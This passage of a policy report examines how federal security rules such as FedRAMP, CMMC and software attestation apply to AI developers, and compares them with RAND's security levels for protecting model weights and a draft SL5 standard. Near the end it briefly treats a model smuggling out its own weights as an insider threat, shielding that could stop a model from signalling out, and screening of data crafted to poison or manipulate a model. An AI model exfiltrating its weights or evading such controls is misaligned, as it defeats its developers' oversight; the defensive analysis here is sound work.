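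The cluster that trained the base model months earlier never held the manuals, so it stays out of scope if the developer keeps it properly separate from the fine-tuning machines. FedRAMP's scope test leaves some room to argue that a training cluster could affect agency data through the model it produces. CMMC leaves much less, because SP 800-171 aims to keep CUI confidential and a training cluster normally provides no security function.

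The weight store is harder to classify. It sends the base model to the fine-tuning cluster and receives no manuals, which would put it out of scope. But if engineers save the fine-tuned weights there, its status depends on whether those weights are themselves CUI.

When a mechanic types CUI into the finished, hosted model, the cloud rules cover the service that receives it. But if one of the developer's engineers later downloads that conversation to an office laptop to investigate a bug, the laptop comes into scope.

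These clauses can also affect a developer that has no defense contract. A defense contractor that stores CUI with an outside cloud provider must choose one that meets FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent. An engineer at a missile supplier therefore can't paste drawings marked as CUI into an ordinary chatbot subscription. Secureframe estimates that the defense supply chain includes 200,000 to 300,000 companies, so the market for certified AI services is sizable. But this demand is for a secure service, which a developer can offer without changing its training systems.

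### Whether model weights are ever CUI

The weights of a commercial model are almost certainly not CUI while the developer holds them. The federal CUI rule covers only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was made for it. The weights of a model that a developer trained for its own business fall within that exclusion, however dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands.

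*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary business information as a category of CUI. Officials who receive a copy of a developer's model weights in confidence might therefore owe the developer a duty to protect that copy as CUI. The developer would have no new obligations for its original.

It is less certain whether weights fine-tuned on CUI are themselves CUI, because they may hold recoverable traces of it. If the aircraft model can reproduce pages of the manuals, its weights in effect store those pages, and it makes sense to treat the weights as CUI. But fine-tuning may leave nothing recoverable, and it is hard to prove either way. The clauses don't mention model weights. A cautious developer would treat the fine-tuned weights as CUI until the contracting officer gives a written answer.

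That choice would require every machine that stores or runs the fine-tuned model to meet the 110 requirements, which would also protect something close to the base model. But the developer could reduce this effect by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside an unchanged base model. Only the adapter would carry traces of the manuals. The base weights would need protection on the machines that run the two together, but the developer could keep its other copies anywhere.

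A model built under contract is the most likely to count as CUI because the developer creates it for the government, but it must still fit a recognized category. One category, controlled technical information, covers restricted technical information with a military or space use. A model that the Navy pays a company to train on submarine sounds would probably fit, but a general writing assistant might not, even if the department paid for all of it.

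If the weights qualify, the cluster that trains them is in scope from the first checkpoint, even if every training file came from public sources. This is the clearest case in which the existing clauses cover a training system. But frontier developers normally train a general model with their own money and then sell access to it, so they don't normally fit this case.

Officials also have to recognize and mark the information correctly. Several industry groups told the department in August 2026 that unclear or inconsistent CUI marking was among the biggest causes of cost and confusion. Program offices that struggle to mark ordinary drawings will probably find model weights harder to mark.

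### Exits from the rules

A developer can avoid most of these duties lawfully, even while doing business with the military.

The CUI and CMMC clauses don't apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, so a developer can avoid them by selling only those products. Companies sell such products in quantity to the public and offer them to the government without changes. Not every commercial product qualifies. A model that the developer has tuned for military users probably wouldn't, because it has been changed. The definition covers items of supply, so a downloaded program fits it more easily than a subscription to an online service.

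An other transaction agreement gives a developer a broader way to avoid the DFARS clauses, which apply only if the parties write them into the agreement. If the developer later moves from a prototype to an ordinary production contract, the standard clauses would then apply.

Companies with a small amount of defense work probably most often keep all their CUI in an enclave, a separate network for that purpose. A developer could rent space in a government cloud, give accounts to 40 engineers and do all its defense fine-tuning there. An assessor would examine the enclave and the systems that protect it. The developer's thousands of other employees and the clusters they use would be outside the scope of the assessment.

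Enclaves fail when information leaks out of them, and email is an obvious weak point. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems, disclosed that an attacker had broken into one employee's mailbox. IEH said the attacker could have seen engineering documents and possibly export-controlled information, though it found no evidence that the attacker had taken any.

An enclave makes sense for the department because it puts the government's information in a small, well-defended place at a tolerable cost. But like a separate government cloud, it does not make the developer's other copies of the model weights any safer.

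Private customers can make these requirements harder to avoid. CSIS reports that large defense contractors have been demanding Level 2 from suppliers that don't currently need CUI, in case the contractors share some with them later. L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that receive CUI to send proof of certification by July 30, 2026 where its own contracts required certification. A frontier developer can resist such demands more easily than a small parts maker can, and if it agrees to them, it can offer to certify only the enclave.

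### The suspension of Phase 2

The department had planned to introduce CMMC in four yearly phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. From November 10, 2026, Phase 2 would have required many contractors handling CUI to have a certificate from a private assessor to win contracts. The assessor would have read policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested some of the safeguards.

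On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended CMMC Phase 2 and all later milestones. Its stated reason, in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), was that "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supply base quickly (reported in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026).

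The department also cited a shortage of assessors. There were about 100 approved assessment firms, and by March 2026 they had certified 1,074 companies at Level 2. Many suppliers need only Level 1, so comparing that figure with the whole supply chain exaggerates how many companies still need Level 2 certification. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had warned that the department hadn't shown that assessors could meet demand.

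The suspension left the underlying duties in place:

- Contractors that handle CUI must still meet SP 800-171 Revision 2, assess themselves, post their scores in a government database and affirm compliance every year.
- They must still report incidents within 72 hours.
- Government staff can still carry out selected assessments.
- A certification requirement in an existing contract stays binding until the contracting officer removes it.

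The department told contracting officers to remove requirements for Level 2 and Level 3 certification from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts by the next option or routine amendment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Fuentes and colleagues think officials can still choose to require outside certification under Phase 1, but Secureframe reads the same department memos as allowing only self-assessed levels.

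The department's procedure may also be open to challenge. A Lawfare article argues that the memos changed the substance of a binding rule, which normally requires public notice and a chance to comment.

The department asked industry for advice and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said over half supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is limited evidence of support for ending outside assessment, because a company could want both a pause and a better certification program.

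In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the reporting by the security firm Hive Systems, lists clearer guidance for assessors, better CUI marking and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Longer-term options include a move to Revision 3 and credit for work done under other security frameworks. That credit could help AI developers that already have FedRAMP certification. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. As of October 30, these were still options, and the department had set no new date.

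### The argument over outside assessment

Davies argues that passing an assessment shows only that a company complied on that day. Because attackers constantly change their methods, she wants continuous checks that keep up. She also objects that CMMC covers data and does nothing to keep a factory's production machinery running during an attack.

Katie Arrington, a former Defense Department CIO who led the program's early development, took the other side in August, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had made a similar case earlier, calling in-person, independent audits a "fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors do what the CUI clause requires.

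Davies is right that a three-year certificate can become outdated quickly. But a self-assessment also checks security at only one point in time, and the company doing it has an interest in the result. Her argument supports checking more often, not removing the outside assessor. FedRAMP 20x combines automated daily checks with an independent assessor, so the department could have both.

The cost argument is also weaker than it appears, because much of the expense comes from safeguards that contractors handling CUI have had to maintain since 2017, and the suspension doesn't remove that duty. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 responses, and according to Hive Systems, these often cited software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Some respondents objected to the price of the assessment itself, which can be an obstacle for a company with 20 employees.

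Outside assessment isn't an obstacle for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. The department justified the pause mainly by the burden of assessment on small businesses, but the suspension covers contractors of every size. Exempting small suppliers while keeping outside assessment for large ones would have addressed most of the complaint and kept an independent check on any frontier developer that held CUI.

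### Liability for an untrue self-assessment

With certification suspended, honest self-assessment depends more on the threat of a lawsuit. The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly makes a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs the yearly affirmation without checking it can make the company liable. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

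The government can pursue a contractor over missing safeguards without showing that anyone broke in. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* makes this point about the settlements with the defense contractor MORSE Corp, for $4.6 million, and Georgia Tech Research Corporation, for $875,000. In June 2026 LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama that government assessors had scored at −170, agreed to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had left out required safeguards for almost four years.

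Several lawyers think the pause increases this risk. A certificate would have given a company independent evidence that it had acted in good faith, and Fuentes and colleagues advise contractors that an assessment can still provide that evidence.

The threat is serious for a small contractor but much less so for a frontier developer. Suppose the department had paid a developer $2 million, about the value HigherGov lists for OpenAI's 2025 award. Even if a court treated the whole sum as lost, triple damages would come to $6 million before penalties. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so it brings in $6 million in under two hours. Reputational damage or exclusion from future contracts could cost the company far more.

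Liability also depends on what the company promised. If a developer affirms only the security of a 40-person enclave, poor security in its training cluster wouldn't make the affirmation false. If a contract required the developer to protect its weights everywhere and to affirm each year that it does, an engineer who knew the affirmation was false would have a legal route and a financial reason to report it.

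## Attesting to secure development and a clean supply chain

FedRAMP and CMMC assess systems that handle or affect government data. Federal rules on secure software development cover how a company makes its product, so they can apply to a developer's internal systems even if those systems have never held government data. Until January 2026, the main rule of this kind required a company officer to sign a form attesting to secure development practices.

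### What the officer signed

In December 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the systems where the software company SolarWinds built its products. They had hidden malicious code in an update that the company sent to customers, including federal agencies. President Biden responded with a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity that directed NIST to identify secure development practices, which NIST set out in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). In September 2022 OMB told agencies to use software covered by its policy only if the producer had attested to following practices from the framework.

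The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a common form for attesting to secure development in March 2024. Its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the signer to be the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attested that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently used the listed practices. The form could cover one product, several products or the whole company, and it remained binding for later versions until the company told agencies its practices had changed. Willfully giving false information could be a crime. CISA estimated that the form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete.

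A company could instead attach a report from an independent assessor. A company that couldn't attest to every practice could explain how it limited the resulting risk and submit a plan for fixing the problem, but the agency then needed an extension or waiver from OMB.

The form applied to software that changes continuously, such as online AI services. It did not cover other companies' components inside a product. If Palantir sold an agency a product containing Claude, Palantir would attest to its own code and to the steps it took to manage the risks of outside components. Anthropic would probably have no form to sign for that sale.

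### Whether the practices cover training

The first group of practices applies to "each environment involved in developing and building software". A training run produces part of what the customer buys, so a developer could reasonably count its training cluster as one of these environments. But the form limits the attestation to "code developed by the producer", and a model's weights are not written as code. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the officer to sign for the application and leave training out of the attestation.

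The table assumes the broader reading.

| Practice | What it would mean for training | Value against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and protect each environment | Keep the cluster apart from office systems and other research machines | High: a compromised laptop no longer leads straight to the weights |
| Log and audit trust relationships | Record which people and machines can reach the cluster | Moderate: reviewers can spot access that nobody needs |
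| Multi-factor and conditional access | Require more than a password, and check the device or location | High against stolen passwords, low against insiders |
| Limit risky software | Restrict what researchers install on the cluster | Moderate, but researchers may resist |
| Encrypt sensitive data | Encrypt stored checkpoints, if the developer treats them as sensitive | Moderate: the chips still need readable weights |
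| Monitor operations and respond to incidents | Watch the cluster for unusual activity | High if staff notice a large transfer in time |
| Secure the code supply chain and track provenance | Record where training code and outside components came from | Mainly helps against tampering |
| Find and fix vulnerabilities | Test software before release and accept reports of flaws | Low unless the developer also tests the cluster's own software |

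Several of these practices would protect weights well if a developer carried them out thoroughly, but the form requires encryption only "to the extent practicable and based on risk", and provenance only "to the greatest extent feasible". A developer could meet the access requirement with codes sent by text message or with physical security keys, although the codes are much easier to steal.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024), a profile that adds practices for AI to the SSDF, removes the doubt about whether training is covered. Summary slides of the same title (2024) from the Printer Working Group, an industry standards body, list the profile's scope as data sourcing, design, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The profile also recommends that developers protect model weights from unauthorized access and modification,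 which none of FedRAMP's 46 indicators mentions by name.

But the profile is voluntary. CISA's form came out four months earlier and refers to the original framework, so an officer could sign it truthfully even if the company had followed none of the profile.

### The retreat from attestation

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered changes that would have made the signatures easier to check. The order called for contract language requiring companies to submit to CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers (Federal Register, 2025). CISA would check the attestations for completeness and keep validating them, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Executive Order Seeks to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity*. The order also encouraged the National Cyber Director, a White House official, to refer attestations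 that failed validation to the Attorney General, according to King & Spalding's *Biden Administration's Eleventh Hour Executive Order Imposes New Software Requirements on Companies*.

President Trump removed these provisions on June 6, 2025, in the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which gives no reason for the cut. The order continued the technical work by directing NIST to set up a consortium with industry and publish a preliminary update of the SSDF by December 2025. The original requirement that companies sign attestations also survived, according to the Chertoff Group's *The Latest Cybersecurity Executive Order*. However, CISA no longer had orders to build a program for checking those attestations.

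OMB ended the requirement on January 23, 2026, by rescinding the 2022 policy and its 2023 update. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), Director Russell Vought wrote that they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." He also objected that they had diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

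Each agency now sets its own requirements. It must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match its risks. It may still use CISA's form or ask for other evidence. OMB's memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish their requirements, so a vendor has to check each agency's solicitations and contracts. An agency could ask an AI developer to follow NIST's AI profile, but OMB doesn't include the profile among its suggested resources, and one agency has less bargaining power than the whole government.

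OMB's criticism has some merit. A form that takes about three hours to complete can't establish much about a large company's security. Hardware also matters a lot for AI, because the chips hold the weights. But the administration had dropped the plan to verify attestations seven months before OMB called the process unproven. Checking a sample of the forms would have addressed the problem more directly.

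### How much a signature proves

Attestation costs the government little and can cover systems that no assessor visits. A company-wide attestation could, for example, include research machines and training clusters outside every FedRAMP boundary. Attestation may also improve security before anyone checks the claims, because an officer who is personally responsible for a statement has a reason to ask the security team whether it is true.

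The trouble is that a company with poor security can sign the same sentence as one with good security. Suppose half of all developers protect their training systems well, and that 90% of these would sign, along with 80% of the others. The chance that a developer who signs has good security is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

The signature barely raises the chance that the developer is well protected, which was 50% without it. If independent checks cut the share of poorly protected developers who got through from 80% to 20%, that chance would rise to 82%. These percentages are invented, but the value of a signature does depend heavily on how many bad attestations someone would catch.

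False-claims liability deters some lies, but it can usually be enforced only if an employee reports the problem or a breach exposes it. If a spy copies the weights undetected, the developer may still believe that its attestation was true.

### Listing what a product contains

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If researchers find a security flaw in a common component, an agency can search its lists to see which products contain it. OMB lets agencies require these lists by contract, and says that for cloud services they should ask for one that covers the "runtime production environment". For a hosted AI model, that means the software on the servers that answer requests, not on the training cluster.

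An AI bill of materials would also list the models and data behind a product. The Defense Department already asks for something similar from its own software projects. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since September 8, that requires projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If a model is later found to insert a certain kind of flaw, the department can use these records to find the code it generated.

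These lists help a buyer understand what it is running. To prevent theft, a developer would need a different inventory of every place that stores the weights and everyone who can read them.

### Excluding foreign suppliers and models

The government also bans some suppliers. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act stops agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also generally stops them from contracting with a company that relies on such equipment in its own systems, even for non-government work. This second ban can cover an AI developer's training cluster. Congress can therefore set requirements for a company's internal systems as a condition of sale, although checking for a banned brand is much simpler than judging whether a cluster can resist a foreign intelligence service.

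Officials can exclude companies that no statute names, too, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic under a 2018 supply-chain law.

Federal contractors may also face restrictions on Chinese AI models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, creating an AI bill of materials, and setting a standard for documenting where models come from, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Contractors are not currently required to follow these recommendations.

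The chairs cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment a House committee warned about in 2012. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that models will be harder to trace than this equipment, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. It also finds that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

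Models are hard to trace, which is also a problem for the proposed ban. An inspector can recognize a Huawei router, but a contractor might not know that a coding tool it bought runs on a renamed Chinese model. The government would have to rely largely on suppliers' statements about where their models came from, so the ban would share the weaknesses of attestation. A ban could also raise costs, since the committee itself finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. A milder bill moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

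Barring Chinese models could protect agencies from hidden behavior in the software they use, but it wouldn't make an American developer's weights harder to steal. The committee also cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their capabilities without stealing the weights.

### GSA's contract clause for AI

GSA published two drafts of its new clause on AI purchases in 2026, the second much narrower than the first. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. Companies objected to its breadth and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

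The June draft covered only large language models that process government data, but its duties extended down the supply chain to model developers that had no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The contractors' trade association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who is using their models.

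GSA issued the final clause, 552.239-7001, as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to the Multiple Award Schedule.

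The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Will's report describe the main terms:

- The clause applies when the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It normally leaves out a contractor's purely internal use of AI.
- It overrides conflicting commercial terms of service.
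- The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or performance within seven days.
- The contractor must vet its AI subcontractors and show compliance partly through their attestations.
- The government can run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time.
- Foreign-control requirements need not pass down to suppliers of fully open models, which publish their code and data as well as their weights. Models that publish only their weights get no such exception.

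The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data. If a cloud company runs a model on its own servers and the developer only delivers the files, the developer probably has no duties under the clause. A developer that serves agencies directly does have duties, but they concern the government's data. The clause would probably not require it to report a theft of weights from its research cluster.

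Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach during the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The approach makes sense for a clause about data, since a company that only published a model can't protect an agency's prompts. But adopting it removed the June draft's most useful feature for weight security, which was a way to reach developers through a federal contract even if they never handle government data. GSA has promised another round of public comment when it turns the clause into a permanent rule, but has set no date.

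## Comparing federal control baselines with graded security levels for weights

Most federal security rules for AI apply to systems that handle the government's data. In a 2024 study, RAND started from the model weights instead and examined who might steal them and what it would take to stop each kind of attacker. The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which apply wherever the weights are, including training clusters, research machines, public services and customers' own premises. Comparing these levels with federal baselines gives a rough idea of how well an accreditation protects weights from theft.

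### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that help a thief get to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. A real attack would usually combine several vectors.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Use a known flaw in software that the developer hasn't updated |
| Using stolen credentials | 4 | Trick an employee into revealing a password |
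| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploit a weakness in the login software |
| Going around the main defenses | 3 | Find a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Train an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Read signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Plant a device, or break in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tamper with software the developer installs |
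| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribe or threaten an employee, or get a spy hired |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND asked experts to score each attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company. A score above 1 meant the attacker could plausibly use the method, and RAND placed each defense in the lowest security level whose attacker met that threshold. Eight methods were probably feasible only for state-backed operations, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

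### Five attackers and five levels

Each level describes a system that should stop one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs everything in SL1 to SL3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
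|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, working for several days with up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
| SL2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks with up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to $1 million, or an insider | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them; no more than 20 people able to make copies; two independent layers of security |
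| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's support, working for a year with up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a security team of about 100; four independent layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

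An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. The number of layers rises because a strong intelligence service may have a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and could use one to break each layer.

SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts agreed strongly that it was important, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 didn't protect against physical attacks.

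The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The levels are therefore based on informed judgment rather than tests of working systems. They also reflect what attackers could do in 2024, so better attack tools would make the same measures less effective.

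### Why a baseline doesn't convert into a level

Federal baselines depend on the possible harm to government information, while a security level depends on the attacker it is meant to stop. The two often rise together, because sensitive information attracts capable spies, but not always.

An ambulance dispatch system might be rated high because people could die in an outage. Some of the controls in the high baseline would keep the service running during a disaster, but they wouldn't stop someone from copying a file. A frontier model, by contrast, can have a low rating even though it faces very capable attackers.

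NIST also leaves blanks in many controls for each organization to fill in. Its dual authorization control requires two people to approve certain actions, but the organization chooses which ones. One company could apply the control to copying the weights, while another could apply the same control only to deleting backups.

The table below gives the closest matches. Those marked "source" come from RAND or another published document. Those marked "inference" come from comparing the requirements, and reasonable people could place them differently.

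| Federal standard | Closest match | Basis | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate | Roughly SL2 | Inference: both include strong login checks, prompt updates and outside testing | Tracking every copy of the weights |
| SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 | Two of the measures in SL3 | Source: RAND | Interfaces that prevent copying; two independent layers |
| FedRAMP High | One of the measures in SL4 | Source: RAND | Most of SL4 |
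| FedRAMP High on its own | SL2 and some of SL3 | Inference | Strict limits on who can copy weights |
| IL5 | SL2 and more of SL3 | Inference: it adds staff vetting and physical separation | Interfaces that prevent copying; two independent layers |
| IL6 | Much of SL3 and some of SL4 | Inference: it adds a closed network and cleared administrators | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
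| IL6 | A starting point for SL5 | Source: *SL5 Control Catalog* | Controls designed for AI development |
| Protection for top secret, compartmented intelligence | One of the measures in SL5 | Source: RAND | Eight independent layers; special devices for running models |

RAND includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High in SL4, but only as one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds to SL3. A developer that advertises FedRAMP High has therefore not shown that it meets SL4. A developer could also meet this measure without a certificate, because RAND asks only for equivalent controls.

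The matches between federal baselines and security levels apply only to the systems that an assessor examined. If an IL6 copy of a model had much of SL4's protection but the developer's own copies had only SL2's, the developer as a whole would be at SL2.

The federal IL5 requirements come close to RAND's SL3 on cloud isolation but don't quite match it. SL3 calls for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data (RAND's example is AWS's government cloud) and bars other organizations from sharing the machines that hold the weights. IL5 keeps out customers from outside the federal government, but two federal customers can still share a machine.

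### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND wrote its levels as guidance, not as a standard that an assessor could check developers against. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the top level, SL5, into such a standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

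Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so an organization that already uses NIST's controls can see what is new. For each control, the draft quotes NIST's wording, then fills in blanks or adds guidance. It has 43 controls in 10 families, with 42 controls from SP 800-53 and one from NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

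| Family | Controls | Example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical protection | 3 | Every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors |
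| Program management | 1 | Monitoring increases with an employee's access |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels |
| Acquisition | 5 | Contracts for AI chips specify security features |
| Supply chain | 9 | Staff test a sample of chips before accepting them |
| Communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| System integrity | 5 | AI chips refuse code without a valid digital signature |

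In the design, the developer trains its models and uses them internally on a large secured network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves hold the systems that must read the weights directly. Each enclave must be in a single building.

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model. She writes her code on the wider network because the draft bans interactive programming inside an enclave. The developer then tests and digitally signs the code before it enters the enclave and runs on the weights. Only a limited amount of output can come back over the network. To move the finished weights to another enclave, she must have staff carry them on encrypted physical media.

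An AI model that does research could work in a similar way, running inside the enclave and writing experiments that then run on confined machines in the wider network. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating AI research to be a main user of the standard. They count a model that tries to smuggle out its own weights as an insider threat, though this version of the standard has no measures specifically for that risk.

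The SL5 design bans outside connections, so its secured network can't host a service that customers reach over the internet. A developer could use the design for a model it keeps to itself, but a copy that serves an agency or the public would have to sit outside the network, with weaker protection. RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that would hold the weights and let customers use the model without ever releasing them, but knew of no working version.

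### Buildings, chips and people

The draft bases its building requirements on the government's rules for secure intelligence facilities. Protected areas generally have no windows or wireless devices, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The shielding prevents outsiders from reading data in the equipment's electromagnetic emissions and could also stop a model from sending signals through them.

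Chips may be the hardest part to change. An AI chip ordinarily trusts its host computer, so an intruder who takes over the computer may be able to read the chip's memory. The draft requires chips that can block such access, encrypt all data sent between chips and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection. A developer can't add these features later, so it has to persuade the chipmaker to include them before the design is final.

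Staff who guard the weights would fill out a disclosure packet modeled on the government's security clearance form, go through interviews and be screened again every 13 months. They would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. But private employers can't see everything a government investigator can, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help, possibly through classified contracts. Needing that help would give the government leverage over companies that doesn't depend on how much it spends on a model.

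Some of the draft's requirements are stricter than the government's own. Secure intelligence facilities need protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the secure area, but the draft also requires it for encrypted traffic from the weight enclaves. The draft requires a higher level of validation for encryption devices between buildings than FedRAMP does, and each link must have two devices from different manufacturers in case one has a hidden flaw.

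The draft also extends NIST's control on malicious software to cover poisoned training data and text designed to manipulate a model. The developer would have to quarantine all outside data until it passed screening. The draft acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a skilled attacker has made it.

Its biggest weakness as an accreditation scheme is that a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the developer's facilities. The task force lists this as an open question. Some defense contractors have overstated their own compliance, which suggests that the question matters.

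### The earlier catalog that starts from IL6

The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool, takes a broader approach to the same goal. It starts with all of IL6, then changes the selection of controls and adds new ones. IL6 combines FedRAMP High, the rules for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's FedRAMP+ additions. Where two of these sets of requirements conflict, the one later in the list applies.

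Users can add further overlays for specific concerns, such as an AI model acting as an insider threat or an untrusted construction company. The catalog is unfinished, and two of its four optional overlays are placeholders.

Because the catalog starts from IL6, it covers a wide range of ordinary security measures that the 2026 draft leaves out. The draft has few controls but explains them in much more detail. Thiergart and colleagues plan to combine these strengths by building the complete standard on IL6, but haven't yet published a mapping between the two. Until they do, a developer with an IL6 service can't easily tell how much of SL5 it already meets.

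### Official overlays for AI systems

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, but slowly. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only the concept paper and an annotated outline of one overlay. NIST renamed the project that day, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

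NIST proposes five overlays. Four are for organizations that use generative AI, predictive AI, a single AI agent or several agents together. The fifth, on security controls for developers, is the most relevant to weight theft. NIST names model weights among the components the project will cover, so this overlay could give agencies an official text to cite. But the outline NIST has published is for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will need repair.

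That outline, from NIST (2026), assumes an organization already has the moderate baseline in place and adds only what is specific to AI. If the developers' overlay made the same assumption, it would start well below the IL6 foundation planned for SL5. It would also be voluntary unless an agency or a contract required it.

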